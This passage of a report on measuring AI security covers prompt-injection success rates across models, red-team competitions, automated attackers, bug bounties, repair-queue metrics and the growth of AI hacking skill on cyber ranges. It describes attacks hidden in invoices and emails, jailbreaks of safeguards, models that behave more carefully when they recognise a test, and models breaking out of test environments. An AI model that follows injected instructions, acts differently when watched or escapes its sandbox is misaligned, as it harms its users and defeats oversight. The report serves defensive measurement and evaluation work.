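| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates attackers' success in every row, probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. Elsewhere it could underestimate their success, as it would for an attacker who learns quickly against similarly difficult targets. Developers should therefore publish the measured rate at several numbers of attempts. Someone who saw only the 4.7% for Opus 4.5 couldn't have known whether an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed 63% of the time or 99%.

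### People, programs and hours

Large public competitions are one way to test AI against many adaptive attackers at once. In a 2025 competition described by Zou and colleagues, participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 AI agents. Only about 3% succeeded (over 60,000), but nearly all of the agents broke their rules for most of the tested goals within 10 to 100 attempts.

Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with over 500 participants. On a subset of the defences, the human attackers together succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. The researchers concluded that companies couldn't yet rely on automated attackers alone to test defences.

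OpenAI got the opposite result nine months later. When it recreated an earlier competition, its automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human testers did so in 13%. The two results needn't conflict, since Nasr and colleagues pooled hundreds of people and GPT-Red was trained with as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of that kind. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts or hours each side had, so the comparison doesn't show which would do better with equal attempts and time. It is still good evidence that a company with a strong automated attacker shouldn't test with people alone.

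The UK AI Security Institute has measured the effort an attack takes, which may be more useful than a success rate. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. They found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

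A forty-fold increase in six months is real progress, but seven hours is less than a working day, and RAND's OC2 attacker, a single capable professional, has several weeks. Few such attackers, though, have the institute's skill and practice. A company could set a target in hours, such as "at least 200 hours for a specialist team", which would be easier to relate to RAND's classes of attacker than a percentage.

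### System cards in the second half of 2026

According to the passage from the Opus 5 system card, released in July, attackers on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against these models within 15 attempts at the following rates:

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
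| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

These figures are much more comparable than most because an outside firm built the benchmark and the models took the same test. However, Anthropic published the comparison and its models came out ahead, so a sceptic may want someone else to repeat it.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent and recorded no successful attack in 129 scenarios. The Decoder reported this result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If each scenario counts as one attempt, the true success rate could still be 2.3%, which would give attackers a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. If Anthropic made many attempts in each scenario, the evidence is stronger for those scenarios, but it still covers only 129 of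 the situations an agent might meet on the web.

Results for one kind of work don't carry over to another. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time when it worked on a screen, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Anthropic reports adaptive attack results separately for each kind of work, so customers can look up the one that matches their use. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 show a similar pattern. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model had low failure rates against attacks typed directly into a chat and higher ones against attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, as a malicious invoice would.

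In September, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests. The card now states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should consider the results together with evidence that the model sometimes recognises a test. If an agent is more careful when it suspects a test, even a perfect set of scenarios will understate how often attacks succeed, a problem that ordinary software doesn't have.

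### Why two companies' rates can't be compared

Two published failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of 400. OpenAI reports that the model fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded against it 20% of the time.

Both figures may be correct. OpenAI counted single attempts and Anthropic counted success within 15, but this explains little of the gap, since 15 independent attempts at 0.05% would succeed only 0.75% of the time. Differences between the tests probably explain more. OpenAI's figure covers direct attacks, while Gray Swan's benchmark hides attacks in outside content. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, the same attacker used in the test. The low rate shows that the training worked, but attacks from a source not used in training are a better test. For the same reason, Nasr and colleagues warn developers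 not to treat any automated attack as a target for their defences.

Comparisons in the press often mix unlike tests. A VentureBeat table lists attack success rates of 4.7% for Opus 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 5% for OpenAI's older o1 in the same row. According to the table's notes, the Opus 4.5 figure comes from campaigns of 200 attempts, the others come mostly from single attempts, and the GPT-5 figure predates OpenAI's patch of the model. A buyer can't tell from that row which model is safer.

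The judge's errors also matter, especially when success rates are low. Suppose 0.2% of attacks succeed, and an automated judge counts 1% of the failed attacks as successes. The reported rate will be about 1.2%, six times too high. A judge that instead misses half of the real successes would report 0.1%. Nasr and colleagues found automated judges unreliable, partly because the judges are also models that an attack can fool.

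A common test protocol would therefore have to fix at least the following:

- the tasks, the tools the agent can use and the data it can reach
- what the attacker knows, and what the attacker sees after each attempt
- the budget in attempts, hours, computing power and money, including practice on copies
- who attacks, and whether the developer has trained its model against the same attacker
- what counts as a success, and how to score the harm
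- who or what judges success, with an error rate from a sample that people have checked
- which safeguards are switched on, and whether customers get the same ones
- which legitimate tasks the agent has to complete in the same test
- how to report the result: the number of attempts and successes, and the rate at, say, 1, 10 and 100 attempts

A common test carries the risk that developers will train their models to pass it. OpenAI says its latest models already score so close to perfect on several commonly used tests that those tests can't measure further progress. The protocol should therefore keep the rules the same, but testers should write new attack scenarios for each round and keep them secret beforehand.

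Agreeing on which attacker to test against is harder. GPT-Red may be the strongest automated attacker, but OpenAI keeps it internal so that criminals can't use it, which also prevents competitors from testing against it. A government institute or an independent laboratory could hold such a model and run it against everyone's agents. Governments already do some of this with individual companies. OpenAI, for example, has had the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation attack its agents to look for weaknesses.

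### Attacking the company itself

An agent that resists every malicious invoice is little help if an attacker can log in to the servers behind it, so developers also pay people to attack their own networks, offices and staff. In December 2025, OpenAI said it had asked expert red teams to try to get past all of its defences, as a determined and well-resourced attacker would.

Such a test rarely produces a meaningful success rate. A full trial of SL3 is so long and expensive that a developer might run only one a year, and if the attackers fail, that is only weak evidence that the next team would fail too. The developer can learn more by starting some tests partway in, for instance by giving the team an engineer's password. Each test then takes less time, and the team can find weak inner defenses even when the outer one is strong. These shorter tests also measure how long the developer takes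 to detect an attack.

A bug bounty pays outsiders for each flaw they report. OpenAI raised its rewards in November 2026. Centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí*, a Czech report, gives a maximum of $30,000 for a critical flaw in OpenAI's main products. The basic reward for exceptional findings goes up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses.

Bug bounties find real flaws, but they can't measure how often attackers succeed, because nobody counts the people who tried and failed. Like a clean breach record, a month without reports is weak evidence of security, since someone may have found a flaw and sold it elsewhere. RAND gives the example of an exploit for a popular browser that cost $500,000 to develop, so even OpenAI's top reward may not tempt someone who could sell to a government.

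Researchers at the security firm Cathedral Systems got into some of Anthropic's internal systems through other companies' software as part of a bounty programme, according to *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité*, a French report by KultureGeek. They reached several commercial, personnel and IT environments. Anthropic said they hadn't reached customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights.

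This was a successful attack on the company's office systems. It may not have tested the protection of the weights, because the researchers may not have tried to reach them or the programme's rules may not have allowed it. Test reports should state what was out of bounds for the attackers, just as a certificate states its scope.

On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would join its next security sprint, a concentrated search for weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. Cathedral's researchers will work with OpenAI's staff and use its models. No results seem to have come out yet, but OpenAI has published figures from its previous sprint, in which a quarter of its product engineers took part, according to Centrum.cz.

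OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes how more than 250 people used AI agents to search over 100 service areas. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Agents identified 37% of the findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% in a running copy of the software. After that check, the false-positive rate was 0.81%. Engineers later reversed 0.53% of the fixes. OpenAI also found that some fixes added to the code weren't yet running everywhere, which a count of completed repairs would have missed.

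These numbers describe a fast and fairly accurate repair process. They don't show how secure OpenAI is, partly because it gives most of them as percentages without totals, and mainly because nobody knows how many flaws the search missed. A company can estimate that number if two teams search the same system independently. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

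$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If the invented developer's own team finds 60 flaws and an outside firm finds 40, including 24 that the team also found, the estimated total is 100. Together they have found 76, so about 24 remain undiscovered.

The estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, which is likely when they use the same AI model. In OpenAI's coming sprint, Cathedral's people will bring their own methods but use OpenAI's models, so the two groups may miss the same flaws. A developer that wants to know what it has missed should have at least one outside team use a different company's model, or no model.

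OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models to attack the isolation around its own training systems. Such testing can also delay a company's main work. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks while it hardened and attacked its research environments. The invented developer should budget for such delays when it plans a test, or its managers will be tempted to postpone testing whenever a product launch is near.

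## Measuring how quickly a defence adapts

A test against an adaptive attacker shows how well a defence works at the time of the test. Attackers then find a new method, and the company has to notice it, fix the weakness and check the fix. Adaptive defence is the ability to keep doing this, and a company can measure it by recording when each step happens.

A defence can work well against current attacks without being able to adapt to new ones. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) tested a language model as the defender of simulated networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 machines. The model held the attacker's successful moves between machines to about 1% of steps on all three networks, without retraining. But the attacker was a script that followed a fixed sequence, so the test doesn't show how the model would respond to an attacker who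 learned something new.

*Metrics Towards Measuring Cyber Agility* (Mireles, Ficke and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the time between changes to a defence from the time until a change that helps. In its example, a defender makes a change on day 3 that weakens the defence against the original attack, and another on day 4 that strengthens it. The defender therefore took three days to change and four to improve. A company that updates its filter every night could score very well on the first measure without ever making a change that helps.

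Mireles and colleagues also define a "lagging-behind time", which is roughly how old an attack has to be before the current defence handles it acceptably. If the invented developer's filter always handles attacks that are at least three months old, but not newer ones, its lagging-behind time is three months.

### Four measures

This section counts two attacks as the same type if one fix stops both, and counts each confirmed place where an attack works as one finding. A single type can therefore produce many findings.

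| Measure | Calculation | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation lag | Mean time from the discovery of an attack type to a tested defence running everywhere | Dates of discovery, passed test and full deployment, including for types that are still open |
| Permanent tests | Share of confirmed findings for which an automatic test now runs before every release | A list of findings, each linked to its test |
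| Recurrence rate | Share of fixed weaknesses that give way when someone varies the attack | The original attacks, new variants, and the number of attempts at each fix |
| Working fixes | Share of attempted fixes that stop the attack and leave the service working | A replay of the attack and a set of legitimate tasks, both run after the fix |

The lag should start at the earliest known description of the attack, whether from inside or outside the company. Otherwise a company whose staff read no security research would appear to adapt quickly. The lag should end when the last affected machine runs the fix, since OpenAI found in its own sprint that some completed fixes weren't yet running everywhere.

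The adaptation lag alone doesn't show which part of the response was slow. *How do we measure adaptive capability?*, a post in a blog series on Korean security governance, suggests timing three stages separately: working out whether a new threat matters, putting some protection in place, and searching the rest of the company for the same weakness. The protection can be temporary, such as switching off a feature. That is sensible in an emergency, but the adaptation lag should still include the time until a tested defence replaces it.

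A permanent test is useful only if it fails on the old, vulnerable version, so staff should run it there once. Someone other than the author of a fix should write the variants. The number of attempts should stay the same each quarter, because more attempts will find more failures.

The four measures work best together. A team can cut its lag by blocking anything suspicious, but the share of working fixes will then fall. It can also write fixes that stop only the exact attack reported, which will raise the recurrence rate.

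### How many attack types are open at once

Little's law, a basic result in the theory of queues, connects the lag to the number of known attack types that still work. Suppose $N$ new types appear over a long period $T$, and each stays open for a mean time $W$. Together they are open for a total time of $NW$. Dividing by $T$ gives the average number open at any moment, and since $N/T$ is the arrival rate $\lambda$,

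$$L = \frac{NW}{T} = \lambda W$$

If the invented developer learns of two new types a month and takes 1.5 months on average to deal with each, three are open at a typical moment. If attackers with better AI models double the arrival rate to four a month, the lag has to fall to 0.75 months to keep the number at three. If the developer still takes 1.5 months, six types will be open.

The law applies to the mean lag, not the median. Suppose the developer takes half a month to close each of nine types and 10.5 months to close the tenth. Using the median of half a month would give an average of one open type, but the mean is 1.5 months, which gives the true average of three. In real data the gap between mean and median can be much larger. Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, found that the mean time to resolve an issue in Apache's open-source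 projects was 10.7 times the median.

It also needs a steady state, in which the company closes types about as fast as new ones arrive. Otherwise, old types pile up, and a mean based only on closed types leaves them out. A team that always takes the newest and easiest type first could report a one-week lag while its backlog grows every month.

Steady states may be uncommon. Stucke estimated that 94% of new issues at Apache, and nearly all of those in the core of Mozilla's browser, joined queues where work arrived at least as fast as people finished it. The backlog still broadly followed the law in both trackers, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.83 between the observed number of open issues and $\lambda W$. Most of these issues were probably ordinary bugs, so the figures are better evidence of how repair queues behave than of how security does.

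### What happens when repairs queue

Little's law doesn't say how the lag will change when more attacks arrive. For that, the developer needs a model of its repair team. In the simplest one, the team works on one type at a time, and both arrivals and repair times vary at random. If the team can repair $\mu$ types a month on average, the mean lag is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

A lag of 1.5 months with two arrivals a month implies a capacity of about 2.67 repairs a month. Each repair takes about 11 days of work, and the remaining 34 days or so of the lag are spent waiting.

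| New types a month | Repairs possible a month | Mean lag | Average number open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.67 | 1.5 months | 3 |
| 2.5 | 2.67 | 6 months | 15 |
| 4 | 2.67 | Keeps rising | Grows by 16 a year |
| 4 | 5.33 | 0.75 months | 3 |

If arrivals rise by a quarter, the lag becomes four times as long, because the team was already busy three-quarters of the time. If arrivals double, the developer has to double its repair capacity to halve the lag. It could hire people, automate part of the work or remove features that keep producing weaknesses.

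Poor fixes also use up capacity. If a share $r$ of fixes fails against variations of the original attack, and each failure comes back as a new type, the team faces $\lambda/(1-r)$ types a month instead of $\lambda$. With two types a month arriving from outside and a recurrence rate $r$ of 20%, the team faces 2.5 a month, as in the second row of the table. A team in that position may gain more from better fixes than from faster ones.

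Overload can also make people worse at choosing what to repair. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models this by assuming that staff prioritise less well once more findings arrive than they can assess. He simulated 260 connected systems in which AI found flaws at eight times the normal rate. Doubling repair capacity left less risk than dividing up the network (0.66 against 0.83 on his scale), and doing both reduced it slightly further (0.62). His abstract suggests the opposite order for networks built around a few hubs, although this simulation used such a network. He assumed the inputs instead of measuring them, so the simulation is more useful as a reason to monitor the queue of findings than as a forecast.

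### An experiment in repeated attack and repair

*RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could make the repairs themselves. Two AI agents took turns working on a small pharmacy-management web application with ten known flaws. The red agent attacked the running application and wrote a report on each flaw it exploited. The blue agent used the report to find the faulty code, change it and restart the application, with up to three more tries if the repair failed. The red agent then attacked the repaired version, and the two continued in this way for at most five rounds.

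A defence counted as a true success only if, after the repair, the attack failed and the application still ran. If the attack failed because the repair had broken the application, the result counted as service disruption. Without the requirement that the application still run, an agent could get a perfect score by deleting the program.

With the red agent's reports, the blue agent reached a true success rate of 80% by the third round and 90% by the fifth, and it never disrupted the service. A comparison group of cooperating agents, working without an attacker, reached a disruption rate of 60% and used more computing than the red and blue agents together. Huang and colleagues found from the logs that precise attack reports had kept the blue agent from making indiscriminate changes. This is a good reason to give whoever repairs a flaw, human or AI, a working example of the attack.

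A second experiment used the same method on a filter against jailbreaks. The attacker had up to 30 attempts at each harmful request, and after each round another model wrote new filter rules based on the attacks that had worked. Over four rounds, the share of requests that the filter blocked rose from 0% to 45%, though the attacker still succeeded with more than half in the last round. The average successful attack took about 11 attempts by then, up from 1.5. Later versions of the filter also did better against attacks from earlier rounds, which is what a permanent test is meant to check. Although the adaptive attacker got every request past the original filter, that filter stopped 96% of the ready-made attacks in one outside test set.

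The web application results come from only ten flaws, so 90% means nine repairs. If the flaws were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Huang and colleagues also say that the attacker became more capable, because its count of successful attacks rose from five to seven, but that count is a running total and can't fall. Both agents used the same model, so they may have missed the same things. The experiment also doesn't measure adaptation lag, because it counted rounds instead of days, and an attacker in a real company doesn't wait for the repair to finish.

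### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

Much larger figures are available from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its strongest models so that they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes a ledger of the results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two editions of it:

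| | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed individually in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Listed as fixed | 202 | 217 |

In eight weeks, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 5,276 of the individually listed findings remain after duplicates and withdrawn reports are excluded. Of these, 217 (about 4%) have been fixed, and another 4,866 are with the software's maintainers.

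At 15 fixes every eight weeks, clearing those 4,866 would take about 49 years. That figure is hard to believe, and the ledger is probably incomplete, since Anthropic updates it only occasionally, in large batches. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, more than twice the number of fixes in the ledger. VulnCheck also sells information about vulnerabilities and has been openly sceptical of the project. Even so, the gap between discovery and repair is so wide that more complete records are unlikely to close it.

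A possible flaw goes through at least two queues, first for someone to check that it is real and then for maintainers to repair it. By 8 October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and checked about 6,000 by hand. It has since let maintainers ask for unchecked reports, which shortens Anthropic's queue and lengthens theirs. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports and had looked at 34 by early November. He rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to decide on nine. Anthropic says 94.2% of its assessed findings are real, but that rate may cover different reports from the ones curl received.

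Repair seems to go better when the people who find a flaw also own the code. Mozilla used Anthropic's model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*. Mozilla could decide what to fix first and release the fixes itself. A frontier developer is in the same position with its own code, but not with the open-source and commercial software it relies on.

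None of these figures shows how many fixes held up when someone attacked them again. OpenAI's count of reversed fixes from its sprint comes closest, but engineers reverse fixes that cause visible trouble, and a fix that fails against a variation of the original attack causes no trouble until someone tries that variation. There is therefore strong evidence that AI speeds up finding flaws, but still little that it speeds up verified repair.

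### One quarter at the invented developer

The invented developer keeps a register of the attack types that work against its invoice agent. This is the register for a 90-day quarter, with negative numbers for days before the quarter began.

| Attack type | Found on day | Closed on day | Lag in days | Days open this quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: flaw in a supplier's PDF reader | −100 | Still open | | 90 |
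| B: instructions in white text | −20 | 16 | 36 | 16 |
| C: instructions in a file name | −10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| D: forged approval email | 4 | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| E: instructions split across two invoices | 15 | 45 | 30 | 30 |
| F: instructions in a scanned image | 31 | 55 | 24 | 24 |
| G: false bank details in an old contract | 48 | 84 | 36 | 36 |
| H: instructions split between an invoice and an email | 66 | Still open | | 24 |
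| I: altered supplier list | 79 | Still open | | 11 |

Type E shows where the entries come from. On day 15 a tester splits an instruction across two invoices, and the filter lets both through because neither half looks suspicious. By day 19 the staff know which agents are affected, and on day 24 they stop those agents from sending email in any job with more than one invoice. Their first proper fix, on day 26, stops the attack but also holds up ordinary monthly statements, so they withdraw it. A second fix passes both checks on day 38, and by day 45 it is running on every agent. The staff also add the attack to the tests that run before each release.

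On day 66, another tester tries 20 variants of the attack. A variant that splits the instruction between an invoice and an email gets through and is added to the register as type H.

The six types that the developer closed had a mean lag of 29 days. At two new types a month, Little's law would predict an average of about 1.9 open types. But the nine types were open for a combined 269 days, which gives an average of 3.0 over the 90-day quarter. Type A accounts for almost all of the difference. It was open all quarter and isn't included in the mean lag because nobody has closed it. Dividing the 269 days by the six new types gives a rougher but less misleading lag of about 45 days.

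For the other three measures, the staff count individual findings and fixes. They received 40 reports, of which 24 were real and new. The results fit on one page:

| Item | This quarter | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Attack types | 6 found, 6 closed, 3 open | The oldest has been open for 190 days |
| Adaptation lag | 29 days for closed types, about 45 with open types included | The slowest case is in a supplier's software |
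| Permanent tests | 16 of 24 findings (67%) | Eight weaknesses could return unnoticed |
| Working fixes | 15 of 20 (75%) | Three more stopped the attack but blocked legitimate work |
| Recurrence | 3 of 15 fixes (20%) | All three failed against type H; the true rate could be between 4% and 48% |
| Search effort | 400 hours of testing | Same as last quarter |
| Decision needed | Replace the PDF reader, or accept the risk in writing | Head of product, within two weeks |

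The range for recurrence is so wide that next quarter's figure could double or halve by chance. Managers should wait several quarters before treating a change as a trend, but they can act on type A now.

### Severity and counts

These measures count all weaknesses equally, but one serious weakness matters more than ten trivial ones. Type A could expose a customer's whole file store, at a cost of $400,000. If each of the other types exposes only the files for one job, at a cost of $20,000, type A accounts for a third of the days in the register but 91% of the days weighted by cost. A team that closed all the other types within a day each would have an excellent mean lag but nearly the same exposure as before.

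The objection is right, but easy to meet. Little's law still holds if each open type is weighted by its cost instead of counted as one, so the developer can report a weighted figure beside the plain one. The developer can also repair the most serious weaknesses first. Stucke estimated that doing so, with no extra staff, would have cut the time that critical issues spent in the queue by 227 days at Apache and 59 at Mozilla. Apache's priority labels barely predicted which issues people resolved quickly, so there was plenty of room for improvement. These estimates come from past data, and nobody has tried the new order in practice.

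The plain count is still worth keeping. Severity is a judgement, and a team under pressure can lower its ratings more easily than it can hide an open case. Attackers can also combine minor weaknesses into a serious one. Putting serious cases first changes which cases wait but doesn't shorten the queue, so a developer that looks only at severe weaknesses may not notice that it is falling behind.

### Companies that look less hard

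The objection that a company can improve its figures by searching less is harder to answer. Suppose the invented developer halves its testing and learns of one new attack type a month instead of two. With the same repair team, the queueing formula gives a lag of 0.6 months instead of 1.5, and an average of 0.6 open types instead of three. The reported figures look much better even though the attack types that nobody looked for still work.

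Glasswing shows the reverse case of the same problem. Anthropic's ledger looks bad largely because Anthropic searched so much code and published the count. A company that had scanned a tenth as much code would have a shorter queue and less embarrassing press coverage.

This is why the one-page report includes the hours of testing. If the hours stay the same and the testers are equally skilled, a fall in new types is at least weak evidence that the agent has become harder to attack. But testers can easily fill the hours with undemanding work, so the developer also needs a way to check what its own search misses.

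Comparing the findings of two independent teams works here too, if an outside firm attacks the agent for the same number of hours each quarter without seeing the register. If the firm finds ten types of attack and the developer already knew only three of them, the short lag covers a small part of the problem. The developer should then add the other seven to the register and measure the lag for each from the day anyone first described it, even if that makes the quarter look worse.

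## Revising a shared baseline as attackers improve

The invented developer can add a new attack to its own register in an afternoon. A shared baseline takes longer to change because many companies have to agree on the change, pay for it and put it into effect. The invented trade group's baseline, for example, includes physical login keys for staff. If attackers learn to take over a session after an employee has logged in with a key, every member will still meet the baseline, but it will protect them less.

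### Dates, triggers and expiry

The group could review its baseline on a fixed date, revise it when certain evidence appears, or let each control expire unless someone renews it.

When the group reviews the baseline on a fixed date, such as every March, members can budget for the review and auditors know which edition applies. The group also has to re-examine old controls that nobody has complained about. The drawback is delay, because if a new attack is equally likely to appear at any time of year, the next review will be six months away on average.

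A trigger starts a revision when a stated event occurs, for example when an AI model breaks into a test network that has every control in the baseline. This removes most of the delay, but somebody has to run the tests, and the tests have to be hard enough to detect a change. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that models were improving faster than the benchmarks for hacking. Companies that would have to pay for a revision also have a reason to dispute the evidence or avoid looking for it. Triggers also mostly make the list of controls longer, as Herley's argument implies.

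If controls expire by default, someone has to show that each one is still worth having, so the list can get shorter. But a useful control may lapse because nobody got round to renewing it. A milder version lets only the evidence expire. A member keeps its limiter but can't claim it under the baseline if nobody has attacked it in the past year.

Anthropic did something similar with the environments in which its models practise tasks during training. In April 2026 it froze changes to them for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use, and required each repaired one to pass a new certification before being used in another training run. Some flawed environments stayed in use too long because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and renewal can easily become a formality in the same way.

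These methods suit different controls. A filter against malicious invoices can stop working within weeks, so its test results should expire quickly. The daily limit on outgoing data slows down even a very clever thief who can't get round the limiter, so a yearly review may be enough, with an earlier one triggered if someone finds a way round it.

### Formal standards and faster documents

ISO reviews each of its standards at least every five years, but a review does not have to lead to a new edition. Editions of ISO/IEC 27001 came out in 2005, 2013 and 2022. The process is slow for a reason, since national bodies vote on the text and companies write it into contracts that last for years. Consultation also reveals problems, as it did with the priority ratings in NIST's Cyber AI Profile, but that draft is now a year old and apparently has no successor.

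A single company can move much faster. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins on 30 July 2026, and by 31 August it had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Testers should check before every evaluation that the test environment is sealed, have the model try to escape from it under close supervision, state in the prompt what is out of bounds, and monitor each run live so that they can end it. Nobody outside Anthropic had to approve these rules, which helps explain why they came so quickly and why they bind only Anthropic and its partners.

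A shared baseline can combine the two. The slow document sets out the goal and method, and a short annex contains the numbers, which a small panel can change within weeks. SP 800-53 already allows this by leaving blanks for some values. For exfiltration tests, the trade group could fill in "quarterly" now and "monthly" next year without waiting for NIST.

### How fast AI's hacking skill is growing

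The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this skill by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a set, runs the models on all of them, and calculates the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend.

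The estimate has weak points. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can barely measure models this capable. AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, which understates what the models can do. Without the cap, they succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a task length. But the trend doesn't depend on any one model, since the estimate before Mythos stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out.

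Other measurements are close. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months using software-task data from METR, a research non-profit. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals and used a 50% success rate. The study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

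### Attacks on whole networks

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. In a range called The Last Ones, the attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts, though no one was defending either range.

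AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports results from a harder range, a company network with stronger controls and no planted way in. The models started without login details and had to obtain the scrambled password of the research network's administrator. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

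| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both costs are below the $1,000 that RAND allows its weakest class of attacker. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, which such an attacker couldn't have done.

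Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further caveats. The range had automated protection but no security team, so a 15-hour attack was less likely to be noticed. One Windows protection was off, and the software lacked recent updates. A misconfigured router also let the models skip a stage by reaching internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. However, AISI regards the results as a minimum. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as seeing "currently no evidence" that the acceleration will slow.

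An earlier outside test had more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model consistently exploited serious flaws but didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. The model scored 52% on evading detection, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. The two testers evidently mean different things by "hardened", so a trigger has to specify the network and its controls.

### What happens between two reviews

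If task length doubles every $D$ months, it grows over $t$ months by a factor of

$$2^{t/D}$$

| Time between reviews | $D$ = 8 months | $D$ = 5.7 months | $D$ = 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| 24 months | 8 | 19 | 34 |

The two-year numbers depend heavily on the estimate of $D$ and on the trend continuing, and AISI warns that its curve is not a forecast. Another advantage of quarterly reviews is that the group doesn't need to know $D$ very accurately.

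The interval between reviews is also only part of the delay. If the group reviews its baseline once a year and members need another six months to comply, the old baseline is 18 months old when they replace it. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, task length has by then grown 14-fold. To keep the growth below a factor $F$ when members need $a$ months to comply, the group has to review at least every

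$$R = D \log_2 F - a$$

months. For $F = 4$, $D = 4.7$ and $a = 3$, that is 6.4 months. If members need six months instead of three, it drops to 3.4. Each month saved in putting a change into effect allows the group to wait a month longer between reviews, and faster installation may be easier to arrange than more meetings.

### Why task length is not damage

A model that can handle tasks 5.9 times as long doesn't do 5.9 times the damage, because many damaging attacks are short. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the UK began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. The figure comes from the annual report of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which also recorded a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. According to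 IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, these attacks used known weaknesses. The attackers had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, which doesn't require models that can handle longer tasks.

The ability to complete longer tasks can also make no difference for a while and then make a large one. For example, a model that completes 31 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones still hasn't finished the attack. And some defences, such as leaving a cable unplugged, don't depend on the attacker's skill.

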